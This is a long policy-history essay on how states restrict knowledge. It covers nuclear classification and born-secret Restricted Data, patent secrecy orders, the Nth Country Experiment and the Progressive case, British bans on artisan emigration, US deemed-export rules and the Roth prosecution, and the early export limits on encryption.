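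Relaxing a control doesn't simply reverse its effects, because a government that has lost its supply once has good reason to keep paying for a domestic alternative, even a worse one. In January 2026, the US eased its rules on Nvidia's H200 chip, and in the same month the Chinese government told its customs agents to block it. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. In the second quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

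## How does a state keep knowledge secret, including knowledge it did not produce?

Governments try to decide in advance who may learn a secret, mainly by classifying it, because a secret can be copied without its owner finding out for years. A smuggled chip, by contrast, is a physical object that customs officers can look for.

### From the marking to the reader

In the United States, the general rules come from a presidential executive order. Under the version President Obama issued in 2009, information is classified when an authorized official decides to classify it. The president, the heads of certain agencies and the subordinates they name have this authority. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security, and the expected damage sets the level. Information is Confidential if its release would cause "damage", Secret if it would cause "serious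 damage", and Top Secret if the damage would be "exceptionally grave". Anyone who later quotes or paraphrases the information must carry the marking over to the new document.

To read a Secret document, a person needs a clearance at that level or above. An agency checks the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, decides whether to trust them, and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. The holder of the document must also decide that the person needs it for a particular job, a condition known as "need to know". For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, and even a general with a Top Secret clearance cannot see what is in one without being on its access list.

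Classification therefore regulates which people may have access to which information. Two engineers with the same clearance can share an office, yet one may be allowed to read a report that it would be a crime to hand to the other. An agency withdraws access when someone changes jobs, but it has to rely on the signed agreement and the threat of prosecution to stop that person from disclosing what they remember.

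Compartments can keep a secret from people who could have used it. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the American nuclear programme, thought its work on the hydrogen bomb too secret to share with its own Military Liaison Committee, so the armed forces did not press for the weapon.

The classifying official also sets a date or event for the secrecy to end, usually within ten years and at most 25. Records of historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years unless an agency has claimed an exemption. Anyone may ask for an earlier review, but reviewers have more reason to worry about releasing too much than too little.

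### Secret from birth

Nuclear knowledge comes under a stricter rule, which grew out of an informal one among scientists. Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) traces American nuclear secrecy to 1939, when the refugee physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their fission results out of the journals so that German scientists could not use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and this first attempt failed. By 1940 American physicists had set up a committee to hold papers back. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded from this that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

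Congress wrote wartime secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft was fairly liberal towards research. During the debate, legislators learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information about the American atomic project to Soviet agents. They renamed the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information".

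The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 act and opened nuclear power to private companies, defines the category as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

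Because its definition covers "all" data of the relevant kind, Restricted Data is secret until an official releases it, whoever thought of it. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified", and the 25-year declassification timetable does not apply to it. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), points out that under the executive order, by contrast, an official can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. The newsletter adds that if a private citizen sketched a nuclear weapon on a napkin, the government could in theory claim the napkin.

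One argument for such a broad rule is that a workable bomb design is equally dangerous whether a government laboratory or a hobbyist produced it, and it could spread while an official was still deciding whether to classify it. However, people outside the system can't easily tell when they have broken the rule, because the government does not publish a list of what it is keeping secret. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine stopped the presses, changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

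### What secrecy cost Britain

The 1946 act made no exception for allies. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the bomb, and British scientists had gone to Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory. Few members of Congress knew of the agreement when they voted on the act, which made it a crime for American scientists to discuss weapon design with British colleagues who had helped to develop it.

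Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own atomic bomb, and tested one in October 1952, after spending more than five years and a good deal of scarce money on work that partly repeated what the United States, its closest ally, had already done. The Soviet Union, the main target of American secrecy, had tested a bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had given it the design in 1945. The United States stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain too late to prevent that crucial leak, and Fuchs's arrest in 1950 made it less willing to resume.

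The 1954 act allowed the United States to share some military information with allies, but not weapon designs. In November 1957 Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb, and in July 1958 Congress amended the law to allow sharing design information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. In practice that meant Britain, and the two governments signed an agreement the same month. An ally therefore had to repeat most of the work before it could qualify for help. Britain then received extensive help. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, an American weapons designer named James Frank later led an office that helped the British fit their submarine missiles with Polaris-type warheads.

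### Secrecy orders on patents

Patents pose a problem for a government that wants to keep secrets, because an inventor gets one only by describing the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. The United States held back some applications during both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended this power into peacetime. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains that without the Act, the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime secrecy orders and released the inventions they covered.

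Staff at the patent office compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency. If the head of the agency believes that publication would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. An inventor who then tells anyone about the invention without permission risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The current list is classified, but a 1971 list that FAS obtained included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents.

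Some secrecy orders closely resemble export controls. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes one type that lets inventors make wide use of their technical data as long as no disclosure amounts to an unlawful export. Another type puts the patent application under the same rules as any classified document, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An inventor who wants to file abroad before filing in the United States also needs a government licence.

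An order lasts for one year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. An inventor can petition the USPTO to cancel the order, and the USPTO passes the petition to a defence agency for a decision. It expects about five such petitions a year. An inventor can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thinks an appeal is unlikely to succeed because applicants may not know why the government chose their invention.

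The most recent count, from a patent attorney's video, *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), is 6,543 secrecy orders in force. Hansen says that 18 of the orders issued in fiscal year 2025 applied to private inventors. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, ends a year earlier with 6,471 in force. It shows that the government imposed 674 new orders in the five fiscal years to 2024 and cancelled 81. The annual number of new orders rose from 45 to 356, and the navy and air force requested most of those issued in 2024. Only 76 of the 674 were "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors, and none of these were issued in 2024. Most of the others cover work that the government did itself or paid for.

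The act gives inventors a right to compensation, which a House committee concluded in 1980 was "more illusory than real". One reason, Hansen explains, is that an inventor has to prove a loss, and an invention that has never reached the market leaves little evidence of what it would have earned. An invention also doesn't necessarily receive a patent after its secrecy order ends. When FAS (2018) reported on the inventions released from secrecy that year, the patent office had no record that any of them had since received one.

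Nestor argues that the system has also become less effective. Since 2013, American patent law has given inventors more room to disclose an invention before applying, particularly if they disclose it abroad, so a secrecy order can come after the invention is already public. The act also does nothing about inventors who never apply for a patent. This is a growing problem when a company can keep a discovery secret and sell products or services based on it.

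### The classification of SILEX

The Atomic Energy Act lets the US government restrict knowledge it did not produce. In 1992 the Australian company Silex Systems began developing SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same process can make reactor fuel or, if continued long enough, bomb material. The American company USEC bought the rights to develop SILEX in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that parts of this private work were now Restricted Data.

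The department was following a regulation it had adopted in 1998, after public interest groups attacked the idea that the state could classify private research. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy may classify such research, in writing, and the department must announce the decision. SILEX was the first case under this rule and, according to Secrecy News, the first classification of private information under the act in over twenty years. Officials later told FAS that the government had also classified at least one other private enrichment process, as well as laser fusion work by the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had told "any person" who demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to report it.

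The owners of SILEX did not contest the decision and had little reason to, since they wanted to build plants in the United States and needed its government's approval anyway. A company whose market lay outside the nuclear industry might have contested it. The Australian government also classified the technology, according to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, and commercial work continued under both countries' security rules. American regulators later licensed a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over objections from FAS and others that the process made it easier to spread nuclear weapons. Classification limited who could learn the details but left the technology in use.

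### The Nth Country Experiment

This secrecy is worthwhile only if outsiders can't readily work out the secrets for themselves. In spring 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out whether they could. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons by then, and officials worried about which country would be next, the "Nth country". Livermore asked two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to use only published sources to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

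The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all contact with classified information. They communicated only in writing with the committee supervising them, because they might have learned from a member's surprised expression that they were on the right track. Any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data as soon as it existed, so the laboratory had to give them security clearances.

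Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had designed a plutonium implosion bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, rather than the simpler type used at Hiroshima, partly because implosion was a more interesting problem. The design was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the bomb, which would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. After their final briefing at Livermore, Frank, who edited the project's report, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

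Historians disagree about how much this proves. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, stresses that two of the laboratory's own reviewers thought the physicists were too confident about the yield, and that calculations with Livermore's secret codes disagreed with their numbers. He concludes that there was no evidence the design was a success. However, records the National Security Archive published in 2025 show that Frank told official audiences the experiment had succeeded, and that a State Department notice called the design "workable". This weakens Wellerstein's claim, though Frank was not a neutral judge and the predicted yield is still secret. The list of public books and papers the physicists used is also still secret.

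The experiment tested only the design. Making the parts would have required tacit knowledge that nobody had tested, and the report estimated that a country would need about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium, plus $10 million a year to run them. Frank said the three physicists were among the best quarter of new American PhDs, and he doubted that just any three could have done it. Above all, the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not. By the mid-1960s, then, secrecy about a basic fission bomb was probably adding at most a few years of design work for a capable country, which could do much of that work while building its reactor. Controls on nuclear material were a much bigger obstacle.

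### The Progressive case

The hydrogen bomb was a harder case, because the Livermore physicists had seen no way to design one credibly without a test explosion. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no clearance. He spent six months reading public sources, visiting weapons plants with official permission and questioning the staff, and pieced together how the American design worked. In February 1979 the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check his article for accuracy. The department replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the editors refused, the department sued to stop publication.

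Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, a *New York Law Journal* column, called the government's theory unique. Under this theory, the government had to show only that what Morland had written met the definition of Restricted Data and that he had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation, not that he had obtained a classified document. Its lawyers also argued that facts which are harmless separately can become dangerous when combined. The magazine's lawyers said the material was already public and relied on the US Constitution's strong presumption against "prior restraint", an order that forbids publication in advance. The Supreme Court had upheld that presumption eight years earlier, when it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

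In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), federal trial judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. Warren accepted that nobody could build the bomb from the article alone, since that takes large industrial plants and skilled scientists. But only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, and he was concerned that the article could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Governments make much the same case for export controls.

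Warren also relied on what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage a cherished freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. The problem with this reasoning is that it favours restraint whenever somebody can describe a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. Warren tried to limit it by pointing out that Congress had passed a specific law on the subject, and that readers could debate nuclear policy without the technical passages.

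The secret did not last long, and the lawsuit helped to reveal it. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that official statements in the case had in effect confirmed Morland's account. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren ruled that the government had declassified them by mistake and that this did not make them public. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own reconstruction in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September 1979.

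The government then dropped its case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals' *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only a dismissal on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. But the opinion is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which does not bind other courts. No appeals court has decided whether the government can forbid citizens to publish nuclear designs they worked out themselves.

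### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told the government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". These systems protect data such as bank transfers and private messages. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The agencies did not name the companies or describe the discoveries.

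The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it was separate from work on newer encryption methods that the AI company Anthropic had published that week (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the affected algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

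Some AI companies and the American government therefore know things about current encryption that they have not made public, and the British government knows at least some of them. Officials have not said whether the companies chose to stay silent or whether the American government asked or ordered them to. The NSA says the companies worked with the government to "responsibly disclose" their findings. Security researchers commonly use that phrase when they report a flaw privately and withhold the details until people have had time to fix it. The NSA's wording suggests that the companies cooperated, but it does not rule out pressure.

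The older laws would give the government only a weak basis for ordering secrecy. Cryptography falls outside the definition of Restricted Data, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. The government can classify its own reports on the discoveries, and it can bind a company through a contract or employees through their clearances. But under the executive order it can't classify what a company found by itself and still controls. Export rules might restrict what the company tells foreigners. Unless one of these restrictions applies, the companies are probably keeping quiet by choice, as Szilard's colleagues did in 1939, and any of them could publish.

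## How have governments controlled people and what they know how to do?

Departing workers take their skills with them, even if their employer makes them hand in their documents. Governments have therefore tried to stop skilled people from leaving, to limit whom they may teach, and to vet foreigners who come to learn. Britain began imposing such controls in the early eighteenth century, when its main worry was losing its lead in manufacturing.

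### Britain's artisans and machines

In 1718, after foreign employers had recruited British watchmakers and metalworkers, Parliament made it a crime to entice a skilled worker abroad. A recruiter risked a £100 fine and three months in prison. A worker who did not return within six months of an official warning lost the right to inherit or own land in Britain. Later acts raised the penalties and banned exports of machinery. By 1799, the statutes covered workers or equipment in textiles, metals, paper, glass, pottery, leather and coal mining (Jeremy, 1977, *Damming the Flood*).

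Samuel Slater got out of Britain in 1789, aged 21. He had served his apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and he sailed for New York without drawings or models. In Pawtucket, Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown owned American copies of these machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power.

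Jeremy concludes from the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the bans, that the bans grew more contradictory and harder to enforce, however ingenious the officials were. Emigrants could lie about their trade. Samuel Mearbeck, who left with his cutlery tools, told customs officers in Boston that an oath is the responsibility of whoever imposes it, not of the man who takes it "for convenience". *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between Britain and France, reports that France also kept recruiting key British workers. Machines were hardly easier to stop. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

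Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843, though the Board of Trade licensed exceptions. Between those dates, a British mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that he might not be allowed to send there. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that many manufacturers disliked the restrictions because they wanted the sales and expected foreigners to work harder on their own machines if they couldn't buy British ones. Kessler makes much the same argument for selling H200 chips to China.

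The bans may still have slowed some foreign industries. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* finds that market forces and technical constraints, as well as deliberate help and obstruction, determined when Philadelphia's manufacturers adopted British methods, so the law's effect is hard to isolate. In 1718, individual artisans held most of the important skills, but by the 1820s machine tools were taking over some of the craftsmen's work, and a ban aimed at people covered less and less of the technology.

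### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that skills like Slater's are also crucial to making a nuclear weapon. In a summary for The Independent, they describe how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" the bomb, and anyone who wanted one later would have to reinvent part of it.

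Britain's slow progress after the war, despite its Los Alamos veterans, partly fits this argument. But its scientists also had to wait for reactors to produce plutonium, which would have delayed even perfectly trained designers. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists nuclear material, processing plants, money and a test site among the things a country needs besides skilled people. The Livermore physicists managed a design from published sources, so tacit knowledge probably matters less for design than for making the parts and judging whether they will work.

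Pakistan got its knowledge of uranium enrichment largely through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium. In 1972 he was hired by a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium in centrifuges. Centrifuge rotors spin so fast that a small flaw can destroy them. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating German documents on a new centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and details of Urenco's suppliers, and soon took charge of an enrichment laboratory.

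Even with the designs, Pakistan did not produce weapons-grade uranium until the 1980s. Khan wrote to a former colleague, Frits Veerman, for technical help, and his buyers ordered parts from European firms. Someone who had only stolen the files would not have known what to ask for or whom to ask. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because prosecutors had not properly served the summons. He later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

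### The Bucy report

Two months after Khan left the Netherlands, a Pentagon advisory panel recommended that the United States reorganise its export controls around know-how. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually called the Bucy report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The panel's four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all concluded that control of design and manufacturing know-how was vital to the American lead and that everything else was secondary.

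The report ranks 17 ways of transferring technology. Building a complete factory for the customer ranks first, followed by licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures. Product sales without operating data are near the bottom, and trade exhibitions are last. Buyers learn more when the seller helps more actively. In an effective transfer, the buyer asks for specific information, applies it, runs into something new and asks again, usually for several years. An AI model that answers such questions may become another way for buyers to learn. Buyers can rarely discover current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

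The panel therefore wanted tight controls on teaching and on "keystone" equipment, the unusual machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. ASML's lithography machines, where the controls on China have worked best, are keystone equipment. The panel thought the government could stop controlling most finished products, except those of direct military significance. It wanted the government to refuse know-how that would give the buyer a sudden leap, but thought it could allow small improvements, because a rival would soon make those anyway. The panel did not trust buyers' promises to use know-how only for civilian purposes, since nobody can take it back once the buyer has learned it.

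Executives from firms such as General Electric, Boeing and Intel held many of the seats, and the advice suited them because they wanted to sell products abroad and already guarded their methods as trade secrets. The report calls the ranking, which rests on their judgment, "obviously arbitrary", although the four subcommittees agreed closely.

### Controls on helping and learning

US arms-export rules cover help as well as equipment. An American who trains or helps a foreigner to design, test or use a military item provides a "defense service", which needs a licence even if no equipment is exported. This rule caused problems for Loral and Hughes, which launched satellites in China, because their engineers had helped to investigate failed Chinese rocket launches. American officials feared that the advice would improve China's missiles.

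In October 2022 BIS applied similar reasoning to chips, requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at plants in China, even if every machine and document involved was foreign. The term covers American companies, anyone in the United States, and American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants within days, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. Like Britain's old bans, the rule restricts a government's own experts, but an American engineer can still move to China and do other work.

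Since 2007, Britain has vetted foreign postgraduate students in sensitive subjects through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Students need clearance before they can get a visa, unless they come from the European Union, the United States or a few other exempt countries. Officials consider the applicant and the proposed research together. The government at first wanted to keep students from learning skills useful for weapons of mass destruction, and it has since extended the scheme to advanced conventional arms and to visiting researchers. Approved students can discuss their work in the laboratory without further permission, but they have to apply again if the project changes substantially.

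### When a conversation needs a licence

In principle, the American deemed export rule applies even to individual conversations. It rests on the idea that someone who learns something in the United States can easily take that knowledge abroad. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which advised the Commerce Secretary, said in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) that no other member of the international control regimes had such a licensing system.

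Suppose a doctoral student from China, studying chipmaking at an American university, asks her professor about the laboratory's plasma etching machine. The professor first has to know her legal status. A student visa leaves her subject to the deemed export rule, while American citizens, permanent residents and refugees are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. For anyone else, the bureau looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian who has become a British citizen counts as British, even if they still have an Indian passport.

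The professor can tell her anything in a textbook, a published paper or a course that the university offers openly. He can also discuss the results of the group's own research if they intend to publish it. He can usually show her how to run the machine too, because under the general definition, information about using equipment is controlled only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

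Then she asks why the machine etches so evenly. The answer involves unpublished design details that the manufacturer gave the laboratory in confidence. If sending those details to China would require a licence, the professor needs one before he explains them, sketches them on a whiteboard or hands her the file. He wouldn't need one if she had a green card. If she later obtains the details lawfully, passing them on to an Iranian colleague may require separate permission, as Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* warns researchers.

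A laboratory with a military sponsor can lose the exemption for open research if it accepts limits on publishing its results or on which nationalities may take part. If the work falls under the arms rules, changing citizenship may not free the student from the restrictions, because every citizenship a person has ever held counts under those rules, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

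Few organisations applied for deemed export licences in the years the advisory committee examined. BIS received 1,056 applications in fiscal year 2007 and approved 85 per cent of them, usually with conditions on what the employee could learn. It returned most of the rest without a decision, often because no licence was needed. Three companies accounted for 54 per cent of the applications recently processed. BIS rejected 24 applications in five years. The low number of rejections might mean that the foreign workers posed little risk, or that employers applied only for safe cases. The committee suspected that many universities and companies did not know the rule existed.

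### The prosecution of John Reece Roth

John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing research with his students. He was an expert on plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control the flow of air over a wing. In April 2005 the US Air Force awarded $749,751 to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company, to develop actuators that could steer a drone. The company passed part of the work to Roth's laboratory.

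Golden (2012) reports in *Why the Professor Went to Prison* that Roth had warned Daniel Sherman, a company founder and his former student, that the project would be "subject to export controls". Roth still insisted on using Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student. As a compromise, Dai would do basic research at the university while an American student handled the sensitive tests at the company. This soon proved impractical, and by July the two students were exchanging their weekly reports.

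*Government's Trial Brief*, by the prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, shows how ordinary an illegal export can look. Prosecutors brought a separate charge for each of six weekly reports that Dai received, and another for a laboratory tour on which Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student, saw a device for testing the actuators and heard how it worked.

In May 2006 Roth asked the university to seek a licence for Nourgostar to join the project. The university's export control officer then learned about Dai and warned Roth not to take project material on a lecture tour of China. Roth took paper and electronic reports. In China, he had Dai email him a draft paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account. Golden found no evidence that Roth opened the report on his thumb drive in China, but carrying it there broke the rules.

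A jury convicted Roth in September 2008. In July 2009 he received 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Burns (2011), a lawyer who writes about export controls, explains that the appeals court required only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the government's list of military goods. The court also held that the data counted as military because the project's final aim was to put actuators on military drones, according to FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011). Roth entered prison in January 2012 and left in February 2015. Sherman, who testified against him, received 14 months, and the company went bankrupt.

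*University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, an Air Force account by Kidwell, calls Roth's conviction the first for a deemed export. Roth had ignored several warnings, so he is a poor example of a scholar who broke an obscure rule by accident. The harm is much less clear. None of the information was classified and the students were not spies, according to The Daily Beast's *He Said He Was Just a Plasma Scientist*. At least half a dozen countries were already studying plasma actuators. The judge said that Roth's actions could have harmed American security, but the offence did not require actual harm.

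### Open research

Roth maintained that his work fell under an exemption for fundamental research. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* describes how scientists won that exemption after a long argument that began with the Bucy report. The most influential contribution was the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report. Its panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of militarily useful American technology, but concluded that very little had come from universities and open science. The panel thought restrictions would also slow American research, so it preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy.

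The Corson panel recommended leaving university research open unless it met four conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from science to application; it had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production methods; it had to offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon; and the only sources had to be the United States and friendly countries with equally secure controls. The panel still worried about the know-how that visitors gain by working on a project for a long time. Where research met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the panel recommended letting the government bar citizens of designated countries from taking part in government-funded projects.

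President Reagan adopted much of the case for openness in a directive, NSDD-189. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control of such research when it is federally funded, the agency should classify it, preferably before awarding the money. The directive makes an exception for restrictions in US statutes, and it does not protect industrial development or production. Roth's contract was to design a working part for a drone, and it came with explicit export restrictions, so the fundamental research exemption was a weak defence.

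### Nationality, loyalty and lost talent

The 2007 advisory committee thought the government's assessment of foreign researchers was superficial. It compared two British citizens born in Iran, one who had moved to Britain soon after birth and another who had grown up in Iran and only recently changed nationality. The deemed export rule treats them alike. The committee also noted that most export violations it knew of involved US citizens, whom the rule exempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most people with access to American technology are Americans.

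The committee wanted officials to judge a person's "probable loyalty" from birthplace, past residence, citizenship and conduct. If officials did it well, this would probably be more accurate than checking passports, but an employer can check a passport in a minute and has no comparable way to check loyalty. Twelve business organisations questioned whether the recommendations were practical, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). Burns (2007) pointed out that the report left it unclear whether permanent residents would lose their exemption. In 2006, BIS had dropped a proposal to consider country of birth, because it thought the nationality a person had chosen mattered more.

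Citizenship can also matter when nobody doubts a person's loyalty. A government has power over its citizens and their relatives at home, and China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese citizens to assist state intelligence work. Citizenship is therefore a reasonable ground for checking someone more closely, but a poor one for refusing them without further checks. A nationality test would have picked out Khan, a Pakistani citizen, but missed Klaus Fuchs, who became British in 1942, before he went to Los Alamos.

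The committee also objected that the United States needed these people. Non-citizens were earning two-thirds of the engineering doctorates at American universities, and companies could move their laboratories abroad if the rules became too awkward. The foreign employees of an AI company raised the same problem in June 2026. The figure of 24 rejections in five years, which defenders of the rule can cite, leaves out people whom employers never considered. The head of an aerodynamics centre at the University of Notre Dame told Golden that he turned down applicants from the Middle East because getting approval for them, or keeping them on basic research, was "just too difficult".

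The United States had already lost at least one exceptional scientist through suspicion of this kind. Qian Xuesen, who was born in China, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets. In 1950 the government accused him of communist ties, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave, officials kept him in the country for five years, partly so his knowledge would go out of date. He returned to China in 1955 and led the development of its ballistic missiles.

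## What happened when the controlled thing could be published as text or code?

Governments have also tried to restrict encryption programs, gun designs, virus research and hacking tools, all of which people can publish as text or code. They have had some success before publication and very little after it.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Until late 1996, the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods, included encryption software along with tanks and radar. The government controlled it mainly to protect the NSA's ability to intercept foreign communications. A State Department official told a court that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information from the agency, according to the appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999).

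American software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad, and in 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve some products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which is a small number for a computer to try.

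In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 workstations that could together test 100 billion keys an hour. He found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested roughly 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long each system would need to try every key.

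| Key length | Possible keys | Goldberg's workstations (1997) | The foundation's machine (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 11 hours | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 82 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^23 years | 10^20 years |

The foundation used its machine to attack the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's own 56-bit cipher, and found the key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. Compared with a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find, and a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10^26 times as much, which is more than any conventional computer could do.

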